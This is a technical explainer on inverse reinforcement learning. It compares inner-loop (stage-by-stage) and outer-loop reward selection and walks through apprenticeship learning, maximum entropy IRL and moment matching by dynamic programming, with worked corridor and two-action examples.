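# Inner-loop and outer-loop reward learning in inverse reinforcement learning

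## What are the two loops, and what counts as recovering the expert's behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function, a numerical score for what an agent does, from an expert's recorded behaviour. Machine learning researchers usually then train a new agent on the inferred reward so that it behaves as the expert did. Control theorists have studied the problem since the 1960s as inverse optimal control, and economists know a version of it as structural estimation. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) lists autonomous driving and Google Maps among the applications of IRL.

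An IRL algorithm improves a policy under the current reward and revises the reward after comparing that policy with the expert. If it builds the policy in stages, one time step after another, it can choose a new reward at every stage, which is called inner-loop or stage-by-stage selection. It can also finish the whole policy under one reward before revising the reward, which is called outer-loop selection. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) describe both options in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*. In an early draft, they concluded that outer-loop selection could not exploit the expert's data in the same way, but they later withdrew that conclusion as incorrect.

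### A small example and two ways to imitate

A finite-horizon Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward for each state and action, and a horizon T, the number of time steps in an episode. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and with a finite horizon these probabilities may change between time steps. The return J(π, f) is the expected total reward from following π for one episode under reward function f. Demonstrations are sequences of states and actions produced by the expert's policy, π_E. The learner is given the demonstrations but not the true reward, r.

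An example adapted from the 2023 paper by Swamy and colleagues uses a corridor with three rows and episodes of ten steps. At each step the agent moves forward one column and can also move up or down one row. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends in the top or middle row and 0 for each step that ends in the bottom row. The expert starts in the middle row and stays there, so its return is 10.

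Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on the demonstrations to predict the expert's action in a given state. It needs no access to the environment. Its weakness is that the training data cover the states the expert visited, while the learner has to act in the states its own actions lead to. Cevher (2025), in *Imitation Learning*, gives the example of ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle in 1989. When ALVINN drove by itself, it could drift from the centre of the road and then had to steer back.

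In the corridor, suppose the learner has a flaw that makes it drop a row with probability 0.2 at step 2, and that it goes straight at every later step. Cloning copies the expert at step 1, so the learner stays in the middle row. With probability 0.2 it then falls to the bottom row and loses nine steps of reward, so its expected return is 10 − 0.2 × 9 = 8.2. A learner that can try actions and see where they lead would find that it does better by going up at step 1, because the slip at step 2 then only brings it back to the middle row and it collects the full 10.

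IRL compares whole episodes of the learner's behaviour with the expert's, so a mistake that loses nine steps of reward counts for more than a mistake that loses one. To do this, the learner must interact with the environment or a simulator of it.

Cloning competes better with IRL than the corridor example suggests. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that with maximum-likelihood cloning, the learner's distribution over trajectories approaches the expert's at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, provided the policy class contains the expert's policy and is not too complex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a comparable rate for a form of IRL with linear rewards. Setting computation aside, they conclude that IRL is preferable when a low-dimensional reward explains the expert but the policy is hard to write down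 directly, and that cloning is preferable when the policy is simple and no reward in the class produces it.

### Imitation as a game

Since the true reward is unknown, a cautious learner can try to do well under every reward it considers possible. Let Π be the class of policies available to the learner and F a class of candidate reward functions. The problem is then

min over π in Π, max over f in F, of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f).

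This is a two-player zero-sum game. One player picks the reward under which the learner falls furthest short of the expert, and the other picks the policy that minimizes this worst-case shortfall. Syed and Schapire gave an early version in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the reward player chooses the weights.

A small worst-case shortfall is useful because, if the true reward r belongs to F, the maximum over F includes the learner's shortfall under r. A policy with a worst-case shortfall of 0.1 is therefore at most 0.1 behind the expert under the true reward, whichever member of F that is. For linear rewards, Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy with the same expected feature totals as the expert must earn the same return, because return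 is a weighted sum of those totals.

The solution to the game depends on which rewards F contains. In the corridor example, if F contains only the true reward, the clone has a shortfall of 1.8 and the policy that first goes up has none. Suppose F also contains a second candidate, which gives a reward of 1 in the middle row only. Under this candidate, the up-first policy earns 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and the expert earns 10, a shortfall of 8.2, while the clone's shortfall is again 1.8. The clone is now the better solution to the game, although the up-first policy is better under the true reward. A larger class protects against more possibilities and pulls the solution closer to what the expert literally did. A class that is too small is worse. If the middle-row reward were the true one and F contained only the other, the up-first policy would solve the game perfectly but fall 8.2 short of the expert.

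Realizability rules this out by assuming that F contains the true reward and Π contains the expert's policy, π_E. Because π_E is in Π, the learner can bring the worst shortfall down to zero by playing it, which leaves no difference under any f. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) makes this assumption and obtains a game value of exactly zero. Most of these papers also assume that the two classes are convex and compact, which guarantees that the game has an equilibrium.

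The policy half often fails in practice. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) mentions human drivers at junctions who read hand gestures that a car's sensors may miss, simulated experts trained on information a real robot lacks, and humanoid robots whose bodies cannot copy a human movement exactly. In such cases, some error remains however much data or computation is used. The slip at step 2 of the corridor would be an example if it came from the learner's hardware. In that case, no available policy could follow the expert's path reliably, but one could still earn the expert's return.

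### Best response, no-regret, primal and dual

Algorithms approach the equilibrium in rounds, each with a current policy π_i and a current reward f_i. A player's best response is the optimal choice against the other player's current choice. The reward player's best response is the f that maximises J(π_E, f) − J(π_i, f). The policy player's best response is the π that maximises J(π, f_i). Finding this π is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which can be hard.

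As Ren and colleagues point out, the expert only has to score higher than the learner under f_i; it need not be optimal. For example, suppose the corridor reward is 1 for the top row, 0.5 for the middle and 0 for the bottom. The expert scores higher than the clone that sometimes falls, but the best response to this reward is to walk along the top row, where the expert never goes.

If both players only ever played best responses, they could chase each other indefinitely, with each new reward undoing the last policy. At least one of them therefore follows a no-regret algorithm, a rule for repeated choices whose average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. If the choice in round i is x_i and its loss is ℓ_i(x_i), the regret after N rounds is

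Σ ℓ_i(x_i) − min over x of Σ ℓ_i(x),

and the rule is no-regret if this quantity divided by N goes to zero. One standard rule, Follow the Regularized Leader, picks whatever would have done best over all past rounds, with an added penalty that keeps successive choices from jumping about.

Swamy and colleagues (2021) call a method primal if it updates the policy by a no-regret rule against a best-responding reward, and dual if it updates the reward by a no-regret rule against a best-responding policy. They add an entropy term, a bonus for randomising among actions, to the dual method's best response. Without this term, the policy tends to shift rapidly as the reward changes, and only the average over rounds comes close to equilibrium. Maximum entropy IRL, one of the most widely used methods, is dual.

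The meanings of "primal" and "dual" vary between papers. Gleave and Toyer use the terms in the sense of constrained optimisation, where the dual variables are the reward weights. The 2023 paper by Swamy and colleagues lists Syed and Schapire's algorithm as primal. But that algorithm applies its no-regret rule, multiplicative weights, to the reward and computes a near-optimal policy for each reward the rule produces, so it is a dual method by the definitions above.

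### Where the reward changes, and three other choices

Here, an "inner-loop" algorithm chooses its reward inside the procedure that builds the policy, and an "outer-loop" algorithm chooses it outside that procedure, after it has finished. The 2023 paper also uses the words in a second sense, calling every best response an inner-loop iteration and every no-regret step an outer-loop iteration, whichever player makes it. A reader who confuses the two senses will mistake a statement about timing for one about learning rules. Three other choices are easy to confuse with the timing of the reward and with one another.

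Whether a method is primal or dual depends on which player uses the no-regret rule, and this does not determine which loop the reward changes in. In the textbook primal method, as Swamy and colleagues write it, the no-regret step finds the best policy for the average of all past rewards. This is a full reinforcement learning problem, as is the dual method's best response. The reward stays fixed until that problem is solved, so the method selects its reward in the outer loop. Their stage-by-stage algorithm is also called primal, but it selects a reward at every time step.

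Methods differ in how fully they solve for the policy before the reward changes. Some run reinforcement learning to completion, while others take one small step and then update the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon in 2016, trains a classifier to tell learner from expert, uses the classifier's output as the reward, and takes a small gradient step on the policy. Ren and colleagues class GAIL as primal. It fits neither definition of the loops neatly, because it never finishes the policy search for any one reward and does not build the policy in separate stages.

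Policy search ordinarily starts each practice episode at the process's initial state. With an expert reset, the learner starts instead in a state taken from the demonstrations, perhaps halfway through the task. Swamy and colleagues compare the benefit to knowing some waypoints on the shortest path through a maze. The learner no longer has to discover the good states and only has to learn what to do in them. Expert resets require a simulator that can place the learner in an arbitrary state. They can also train the learner for situations it will never reach. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get to that point. Expert resets can be used with either loop.

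The combinations that matter most are these:

| Method | No-regret rule applies to | Policy work before the reward changes | Search starts from | Reward selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook dual | Reward | Full reinforcement learning problem | Initial state | Outer-loop |
| Textbook primal | Policy | Full problem, on the average of past rewards | Initial state | Outer-loop |
| GAIL | Policy | Small gradient step | Initial state | Between partial updates |
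| Dynamic programming, new reward at each time step | Labelled primal; solves a small game at each step | Policy for one time step | Expert states | Inner-loop |
| Dynamic programming, new reward after all T steps | Reward | Policies for all T steps | Expert states | Outer-loop |

The first and fourth rows differ in every column, so if the fourth method is faster, the cause could be the expert resets, the smaller problem at each step or the timing of the reward. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison because both methods start from expert states and build the policy by dynamic programming.

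### Return, actions or reward

To say that an algorithm recovers the expert can mean that it matches the expert's return, the expert's actions or the expert's reward function.

Matching the return means making J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) small. Swamy and colleagues call this difference the imitation gap. The up-first policy in the corridor matches the return without ever following the expert's path from start to finish. If F is closed under negation, so that −f is in it whenever f is, a policy that beats the expert under f does worse than the expert under −f, so the game pushes the learner towards equal return. Some methods aim to beat the expert. Syed and Schapire, for example, assume that the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, so their class is not symmetric. Their algorithm can produce a policy that does much better than the expert, and it guarantees that the policy is no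 worse, up to a small error.

Matching the expert's actions is a stricter goal than matching the expert's return. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure it by the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories. When that distance is small, the returns are close under any bounded reward, including rewards outside F. The converse is false, as the corridor shows. Cloning targets this match directly, and it is the natural goal for forecasting what a driver will do rather than driving equally well.

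Recovering the reward means finding an estimate close to r itself. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so a method can meet the other two goals without meeting this one. For example, an expert who stays in the middle row could be following a reward that penalises the bottom row or one that favours the middle. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find a setting in which errors in the reward and errors in the trajectories shrink together. It requires linear rewards, an entropy bonus, enough demonstrations, and features for which no two weightings produce the same behaviour.

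The guarantees for inner-loop and outer-loop selection mostly concern the return. The theorems in the 2023 paper by Swamy and colleagues bound J(π_E, r) − J(π, r), the gap between the expert's return and the learner's under the reward r. For the outer-loop algorithms, π is a uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds. These bounds can hold even if none of the rewards chosen during training resembles r.

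## How does outer-loop reward selection work?

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early algorithm that finishes each policy before revising the reward.

### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Their running example was highway driving. A designer can usually list what matters to a driver, such as collisions and the choice of lane, but struggles to say how much each should count. Their method therefore assumes that each state s has k known features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, and that the true reward is w*·φ(s), where the weights w* are unknown and their absolute values add up to at most 1. Episodes have no fixed end, and a reward received t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

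The feature expectations of a policy are its expected discounted feature totals:

μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)], with states drawn by following π.

The return of π under weights w is w·μ(π). If μ(π) lies within distance ε of the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, the two returns differ by at most ε whatever the true weights are. The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Estimate μ_E by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
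2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Call that margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Hold w fixed and run reinforcement learning until it finds the optimal policy for the reward w·φ.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 4 makes this an outer-loop method because w stays fixed until the policy search ends. This step also takes the most computation, which in the worst case can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

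Step 2 is the calculation a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. Here one group contains only μ_E and the other contains the policies found so far. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every earlier policy, and step 4 as a search for a policy that the classifier will label as the expert.

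Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler projection version, which needs no such solver. It keeps an average μ̄ of the feature expectations found so far and uses μ_E − μ̄ as the weights. After solving for the new policy, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line between μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations.

The projection version also shows why the procedure ends. The new policy is optimal under w, so it scores at least as well as the expert under w. Its feature expectations therefore lie at least as far from μ̄ as μ_E does, measured in the direction of μ_E, and a step towards them brings μ̄ closer to the expert. While the remaining distance is above ε, each round multiplies it by at most

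√(k / (k + (1 − γ)²ε²)).

The distance starts at no more than √k/(1 − γ), so the number of rounds needed is at most of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

The same bound holds for the support vector version. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the bound, which does not include the number of states. A similar formula applies to the demonstrations, where 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ.

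In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator with 15 features. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including one that avoided collisions and one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds per style, the algorithm had found policies that visibly reproduced all five.

When the algorithm stops, it returns a list of policies. For any permitted weights, at least one policy on the list scores no more than ε below the expert, but which one depends on the true weights, which are unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggest two ways to handle this. A person can test the policies and choose one, which requires examining at most k + 1 of them. Alternatively, solving a small optimisation problem gives the mixture of policies whose average feature expectations are closest to μ_E. To run a mixture, the agent draws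 one policy at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. The mixture is within ε of the expert under every permitted reward, so nobody has to test the policies by hand.

### The proof for dual methods

Abbeel and Ng's argument is geometric and relies on linear rewards. A shorter argument covers dual methods in general, which choose rewards with a no-regret rule and use a best response as each policy. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) showed how to solve a game approximately by online learning, and Syed and Schapire applied the idea to imitation. The version here follows the appendix of Swamy and colleagues (2023).

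Write g_i(f) = J(π_E, f) − J(π_i, f) for the learner's shortfall in round i under reward f. In each round the reward player picks f_i on the basis of earlier rounds, and the policy player then answers with the best response π_i. The reward player's loss is the negative of this shortfall, so its regret after N rounds, Reg(N), satisfies

max over f of Σ g_i(f) = Σ g_i(f_i) + Reg(N).

Each π_i is optimal for its own reward f_i, so it does at least as well as the expert under f_i. Hence g_i(f_i) ≤ 0 in every round, and the first sum on the right is at most zero. Dividing by N gives

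max over f of (1/N) Σ g_i(f) ≤ Reg(N)/N.

The left side is the worst-case shortfall of the uniform mixture of π_1 to π_N, because the return of a mixture is the average of its members' returns. If the true reward r is in the class F, the mixture's shortfall under r is at most this worst-case value. The right side goes to zero as N grows, by the definition of a no-regret rule.

If the solver only gets within ε of the optimal return each time, the bound grows by ε. The proof only requires π_i to do about as well as the expert under f_i, which is a weaker condition than optimality. This difference matters once policy search starts from the expert's states.

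The speed of convergence depends on the reward player's rule. Syed and Schapire use multiplicative weights, which keeps one positive weight per feature. After each round, it shifts weight away from features where the learner does well compared with the expert and towards features where it falls behind. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, the average regret of this rule after N rounds is of order √(ln k / N) when there are k options. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of ln k / ε² rounds. Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k instead. With 64 features, ln k is about 4 and k ln k is about 266, so the difference in rounds is large if both bounds are close to the actual numbers.

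Syed and Schapire's mixture contains only deterministic policies, even when the expert randomises. The proof still works, because for any fixed reward some deterministic policy is optimal and so does at least as well as the expert.

### An example with two actions

A simple example is a task with one step and two actions, A and B. The expert takes each action half the time. The reward is either +1 for A and −1 for B, or the reverse. If the reward player can also choose anything in between, the reward is w for A and −w for B, with w anywhere from −1 to 1. A policy that takes A with probability p has an expected reward of w(2p − 1). The expert's expected reward is 0, so the policy's shortfall is w(1 − 2p).

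The best response is A when w is positive and B when w is negative. When w = 0, every policy is equally good, and we assume the solver returns A. We also assume the reward player uses Follow the Regularized Leader with a penalty on w². This rule sets w to a small multiple of the sum of 1 − 2p over the past rounds.

In round 1 the total is 0 and the learner plays A, which brings the total to −1. In round 2 w is therefore negative and the learner plays B, which brings the total back to 0. These two rounds then repeat. The latest policy is always a pure action, with a worst-case shortfall of 1, because A earns −1 if the true reward favours B, and B earns −1 if it favours A. But after an even number of rounds, the uniform mixture takes each action half the time, like the expert. After an odd number N, its worst-case shortfall is 1/N.

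Now suppose both players best-respond. The reward player responds to A with w = −1. The learner switches to B, the reward player switches to w = +1, the learner switches back to A, and the cycle never ends. The average policy is still half A and half B, but only because the task is symmetric.

If the expert instead takes A three quarters of the time, it earns 0.5w, so the shortfall is −0.5w when the learner plays A and 1.5w when it plays B. The two best-responding players repeat the same cycle as before. The learner's average policy takes A half the time, and its worst-case shortfall stays at 0.5 however long they play.

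The no-regret rule does better here because it keeps a running total of the shortfalls, which reflects their size as well as their sign. A best response to the latest policy uses only the sign of the last shortfall. The running total is −0.5 after the first A, +1 after B, +0.5 after the next A and 0 after another A, when the cycle starts again. The learner therefore plays A in three rounds out of four, and the mixture matches the expert.

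### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a different method to find a policy that matches the expert. Many policies can have the same expected feature totals, so they used the principle of maximum entropy to choose the most random one, which requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. Gleave and Toyer derive the later causal form of the method, which works as follows when future rewards are not discounted.

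The problem is to maximise the entropy

H(π) = E[−Σ log π_t(a_t | s_t)]

over policies whose expected feature totals equal the expert's. Features may now depend on the action as well as the state. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to turn it into a penalty with adjustable weights θ, which gives the Lagrangian

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ·(learner's expected feature totals − expert's expected feature totals).

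For fixed θ, maximising Λ over π is a reinforcement learning problem with reward θ·φ and an entropy bonus, so the penalty weights are also reward weights. The dual problem is to find the θ that minimises this maximum, g(θ). Dual ascent solves it by alternating between a full policy search for the current θ and one gradient step on θ.

The policy search is called soft value iteration. It works backwards from the last time step and computes

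Q_t(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)],

V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a),

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)).

Here s′ is the next state, and the future term is zero at the last step. Ordinary value iteration would set V_t(s) to the largest Q_t(s, a). The log of summed exponentials is a smooth substitute for that maximum, and the resulting policy gives every action some probability. The computation builds the policy one time step at a time, but it uses the same θ throughout, so the method selects its reward in the outer loop.

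To take the gradient step, one needs to know how g changes with θ. Changing θ also changes the best policy, but that policy is already at a maximum, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on Λ. Cevher identifies this as Danskin's theorem. What remains is the term that multiplies θ in the Lagrangian, so the gradient of g is the learner's feature counts minus the expert's. Since the aim is to make g small, the update goes the other way:

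θ ← θ + α (expert feature counts − learner feature counts),

where α is the step size. If the expert spends more time in the right lane than the learner does, the weight on the right lane goes up. When the counts agree, the gradient is zero and the reward stops changing.

The name "dual ascent" is confusing because the update descends g, though the same update ascends the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer show that, up to a constant, the expected log-likelihood under the soft policy is the expert's expected total reward minus V_0(s_0), the soft value of the initial state. Its gradient is again the expert's counts minus the learner's. In the likelihood version, the reward can be any differentiable function, such as a neural network. The feature-matching argument then no longer applies, though Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

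The 2008 form suits deterministic environments, where the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If one multiplies this formula by the transition probabilities in a random environment, a large enough reward can outweigh any odds against an outcome. The model then treats a lucky outcome as something the agent could have chosen, and favours risky actions. The causal form avoids this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows when it acts.

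### How entropy lets a single policy match

In the two-action task, let the reward be θ for A and −θ for B. The soft policy takes A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2θ)).

The learner's feature count is 2p − 1, which equals tanh θ, and the expert's is 0 when the expert takes each action half the time. The update is therefore θ ← θ − α tanh θ. Starting from θ = 1 with a step size of 0.5, the probability of A in successive rounds is about 0.88, 0.78, 0.67 and 0.59, and it keeps falling towards one half. The latest policy approaches the expert's, so no mixture of policies is needed.

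Without the entropy term, g(θ) would be |θ|, which has a sharp corner at zero. The expert's behaviour corresponds to that corner, where the best response jumps from one pure action to the other. With entropy, g(θ) becomes log(e^θ + e^(−θ)), which has a smooth minimum at zero, so the policy changes gradually as θ passes through zero. Cevher relates the entropy term to smoothing, a general optimisation technique. The steps still have to be small enough, because a step size above 2 in this task makes θ overshoot zero repeatedly.

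For the expert that takes A three quarters of the time, θ settles at about 0.55, where p equals 0.75. For an expert that always takes A, θ grows without limit and p approaches 1 without reaching it.

The match is exact in these cases because θ is unbounded. If the reward class is bounded, a heavy entropy bonus can stop the learner from matching the expert. Suppose w cannot exceed 1 and the entropy term has weight β. The response to w then takes A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2w/β)). With β = 1, the reward w = 0.55 produces the required probability of 0.75. With β = 4, even the largest reward produces only 0.62, and the learner's worst-case shortfall is about 0.26.

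Swamy and colleagues (2021) bound this cost in general. If the players solve the game with the entropy bonus to within δ, the policy's error in the original game is at most

Q √(2δ/β) + βT(ln|A| + ln|S|),

where Q is the gap between the largest and smallest action values, and |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. A large β makes the second term large because the bonus distorts the goal. A small β makes the first term large because the policy is then very sensitive to small errors in solving the game. They note that in practice, too, the results depend heavily on this weight.

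### Which policy to return

The basic dual proof applies to the uniform mixture of policies. The agent must draw one policy per episode and follow it throughout, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. In a two-step task, a mixture of "always A" and "always B" produces AA or BB, but an agent that draws again at each step will produce AB or BA half the time. Using a mixture also requires storing every policy in it, although Swamy and colleagues (2021) note that a mixture can be collapsed into a single policy. In the two-action task, that single policy takes each action with probability one half.

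Picking one policy from the run is less safe than using the mixture. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one member does as well as the mixture under the true reward, because the mixture's shortfall is the average of its members' shortfalls. But finding that member requires some knowledge of the true reward. If the true reward favours A, then A beats the expert by 1 and B falls short by 1. A learner that does not know the reward can only compare worst cases, and both actions have a worst-case shortfall of 1.

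A person who knows what good driving looks like can supply the missing knowledge. Abbeel and Ng chose their driving policies by inspection, but a policy chosen this way may not match the expert's features closely. When the driving style was to hit as many cars as possible, the expert's value for the middle lane was 0.47 and the chosen policy's was 0.32.

Selection is easier to justify in primal methods, because the reward f_i is the best response to π_i and the shortfall under f_i is therefore the policy's worst case. The learner can keep the policy with the smallest shortfall, which is no larger than the average. In a dual method, f_i is chosen before π_i, and the shortfall under f_i is never positive, so it doesn't measure the worst case. Swamy and colleagues (2023) nevertheless write the standard dual algorithm, with an entropy bonus, so that it returns the policy with the lowest validation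 error. Their theorem for the dual methods they introduce covers the uniform mixture.

The last policy has no guarantee if each policy is an ordinary best response, but it can converge with an entropy bonus and suitable steps, as in the two-action task. The 2021 theorem for dual methods covers a different single policy, the entropy-regularised best response to the average of all the rewards chosen during the run. This result can fail without the bonus. In the half-and-half task, for example, the rewards then alternate between zero and a small negative number, so their average favours B and the best response to it is to take B every time.

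## How does stage-by-stage reward selection work?

Stage-by-stage selection takes its structure from Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), a 2003 algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward.

### Building a policy backwards

PSDP needs a rough indication of which states a good policy visits at each time step. Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, in *Policy search by dynamic programming*, call this a baseline distribution. In imitation, the demonstrations can supply it, because they contain the states the expert visits at each step t. Call the distribution of those states ρ_t. PSDP starts at the end of the episode:

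1. Sample states from ρ_T and find the policy π_T that earns the most reward at the last step.
2. Freeze π_T. Sample states from ρ_{T−1} and find the policy π_{T−1} that earns the most over the last two steps, given that π_T will act at the last one.
3. Continue in the same way back to the first step, freezing each policy once it is found.

Each stage involves a single decision, so supervised learning can handle it. With two actions, the learner starts in a sampled state, tries each action, follows the frozen policies to the end and compares the total rewards. The better action becomes the label for that state, and the difference between the totals becomes its weight. A state where the wrong action loses nine steps of reward therefore counts nine times as much as a state where it loses one. The learner can instead fit a regression that predicts the total for each action. *Necessary and Sufficient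 Oracles* (2025) uses this form of PSDP as a subroutine in larger reinforcement learning algorithms.

The output is a sequence of T policies, which can solve some tasks that a single fixed rule cannot. Bagnell and colleagues tested PSDP on a hallway maze in which all the middle cells look alike to the robot. A deterministic rule that ignores the time always moves the same way in those cells, so it fails from one side of the goal. PSDP found a policy that moves right long enough to reach the goal from the left half, then moves left. This policy needed 21 steps in total over all starting cells, compared with 18 for the best possible policy with unlimited memory.

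PSDP also has a guarantee. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each stage comes within ε of the best available choice, measured as average reward per step of the episode. Then for any comparison policy in the class, PSDP's average reward per step is lower by at most

Tε + Td,

where d is the average distance between the baseline distributions and the states the comparison policy visits. If the comparison policy is the expert and the baseline states come from the expert, d is zero. Multiplying by T to get total reward leaves a loss of at most εT².

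### A new reward at every time step

Using PSDP for imitation requires a reward. Swamy and colleagues (2023) considered two ways to supply one. Outer-loop selection runs PSDP to completion under a single reward and then revises that reward. The other way is to choose a reward separately for each time step, which gives the algorithm they call Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP). A "moment" here is an expected total, such as that of a feature or a candidate reward.

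Suppose MMDP has already found the policies for steps t+1 to T. Let Q_t(s, a; f) be the expected total of reward f from step t to the end if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows those frozen policies. The policy for step t solves the game

min over π in Π, max over f in F, of (1/T) · E[Q_t(s, a_E; f) − Q_t(s, a; f)].

The state s comes from ρ_t, a_E is the expert's action in that state, and a is an action drawn from π. The first term describes an agent that copies the expert for one step and then follows the learner's policy, while the second describes an agent that follows the learner's policy throughout. The comparison leaves out the expert's later behaviour, so the game isolates the effect of one choice.

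In words, the algorithm is:

1. Start with t = T.
2. Sample a state from the expert's states at step t, take a random action and follow the frozen policies to the end of the episode. Record what happens, and repeat this M times.
3. Use the recordings to find the policy whose worst-case shortfall in the game above is smallest.
4. Freeze that policy as π_t. Discard the reward, move back to step t − 1 and return to step 2 of this list.
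5. After the first time step, return the whole sequence π_1 to π_T.

The learner interacts with the environment only while it collects the recordings. Because the recordings contain states and actions, the learner can score the same ones under every reward in F. The random actions also let it evaluate any policy by reweighting the recordings. With three actions, for example, each recording that begins with "up" gets a weight of three times the probability that the policy goes up.

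Swamy and colleagues do not specify how to solve the game in step 3. A solver may try many rewards before it finds a solution, but each one affects the policy for a single time step, and the next stage can use a different reward. The result is one sequence of policies, so MMDP does not need a mixture over rounds like the one in the basic dual proof.

### From stage errors to the return

Let ε_t be the value of the stage objective when the learner plugs in the policy it found for step t, and let ε̄ be the average of these errors over all T steps. Swamy and colleagues prove that

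J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ≤ ε̄T².

The proof uses the performance difference lemma from *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002). The lemma splits the difference in performance between two policies into one term per time step. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) proves it for infinitely long episodes with discounting. For a finite horizon, a short proof hands control from the learner to the expert one step at a time.

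Let J_t be the return under r when the expert acts for the first t steps and the learner acts for the rest. Then J_0 is the learner's return and J_T is the expert's, so

J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) = Σ (J_t − J_{t−1}), summed over t from 1 to T.

J_t and J_{t−1} differ only in who acts at step t. In both cases the expert acts up to step t − 1, so the state at step t comes from ρ_t. In both cases the learner acts after step t. This means that

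J_t − J_{t−1} = E[Q_t(s, a_E; r) − Q_t(s, a; r)].

The right side is the stage objective for the true reward, without the factor 1/T. The learner cannot compute it because r is unknown. But r belongs to F, so the expression is no larger than its maximum over F:

E[Q_t(s, a_E; r) − Q_t(s, a; r)] ≤ max over f in F of E[Q_t(s, a_E; f) − Q_t(s, a; f)] = Tε_t.

The worst reward for each stage replaces the true reward separately in each of the T terms, so a different reward function f may attain the maximum each time. Adding the terms gives T(ε_1 + … + ε_T) = ε̄T², where ε̄ is the average of the ε_t.

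The bound has one factor of T from the number of stages and another from the definition of ε_t, which divides by T because one action can affect the reward for the rest of the episode. With an average error of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is half the largest possible gap when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Swamy and colleagues also construct a task where the gap grows as fast as the bound, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

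The bound is useful only if the learner can make each ε_t small, which it can under realizability. If π copies the expert's action at step t, the two terms in the stage objective are equal for every f. This holds however badly the frozen policies behave, because the same policies follow in both terms. An error at a late step therefore cannot make the earlier games unsolvable. The remaining error in each ε_t comes from sampling and imperfect optimisation.

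If the expert's policy is not in the policy class, some stages may have no solution with zero error. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a robot arm that can bring a peg close to a hole but cannot insert it as a person would, because it has no sense of touch. In MMDP, copying the expert would still give zero error at the stages where the arm approaches the hole. The error would appear at the insertion stage, and more optimisation there would not remove it.

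### The three-row example

The corridor from the first section is a version of DANTE, an example Swamy and colleagues use to compare MMDP with behavioural cloning. In their general form, the slip at step 2 has probability εT, and cloning falls short of the expert by εT(T − 1). With T = 10 and ε = 0.02, these are the 0.2 and 1.8 from the first section.

MMDP reaches step 1 last, when the faulty policy for step 2 is already in place. The recordings show what happens after each first action. Going straight earns 8.2 on average under the true reward, going up earns 10, and going down earns 0. Swamy and colleagues conclude that MMDP, unlike cloning, goes up and matches the expert's return.

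However, this conclusion depends on the reward class. It is correct if F contains only r, because going up then has a shortfall of 8.2 − 10 = −1.8 and going straight has a shortfall of 0. But elsewhere in the paper, Swamy and colleagues assume that F is closed under negation. If F contains r, it must then also contain −r, which changes the stage game as follows (the numbers leave out the factor 1/T):

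| First action | Shortfall under r | Shortfall under −r | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | −1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Straight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 8.2 | −8.2 | 8.2 |

MMDP now goes straight, like cloning, and loses the same 1.8. Other rewards in the class cannot change this, because going straight has zero shortfall under every reward, and when F is closed under negation, no action can have a negative worst-case shortfall. Copying the expert therefore always solves the stage game, and any other solution must also have zero shortfall under every reward in F.

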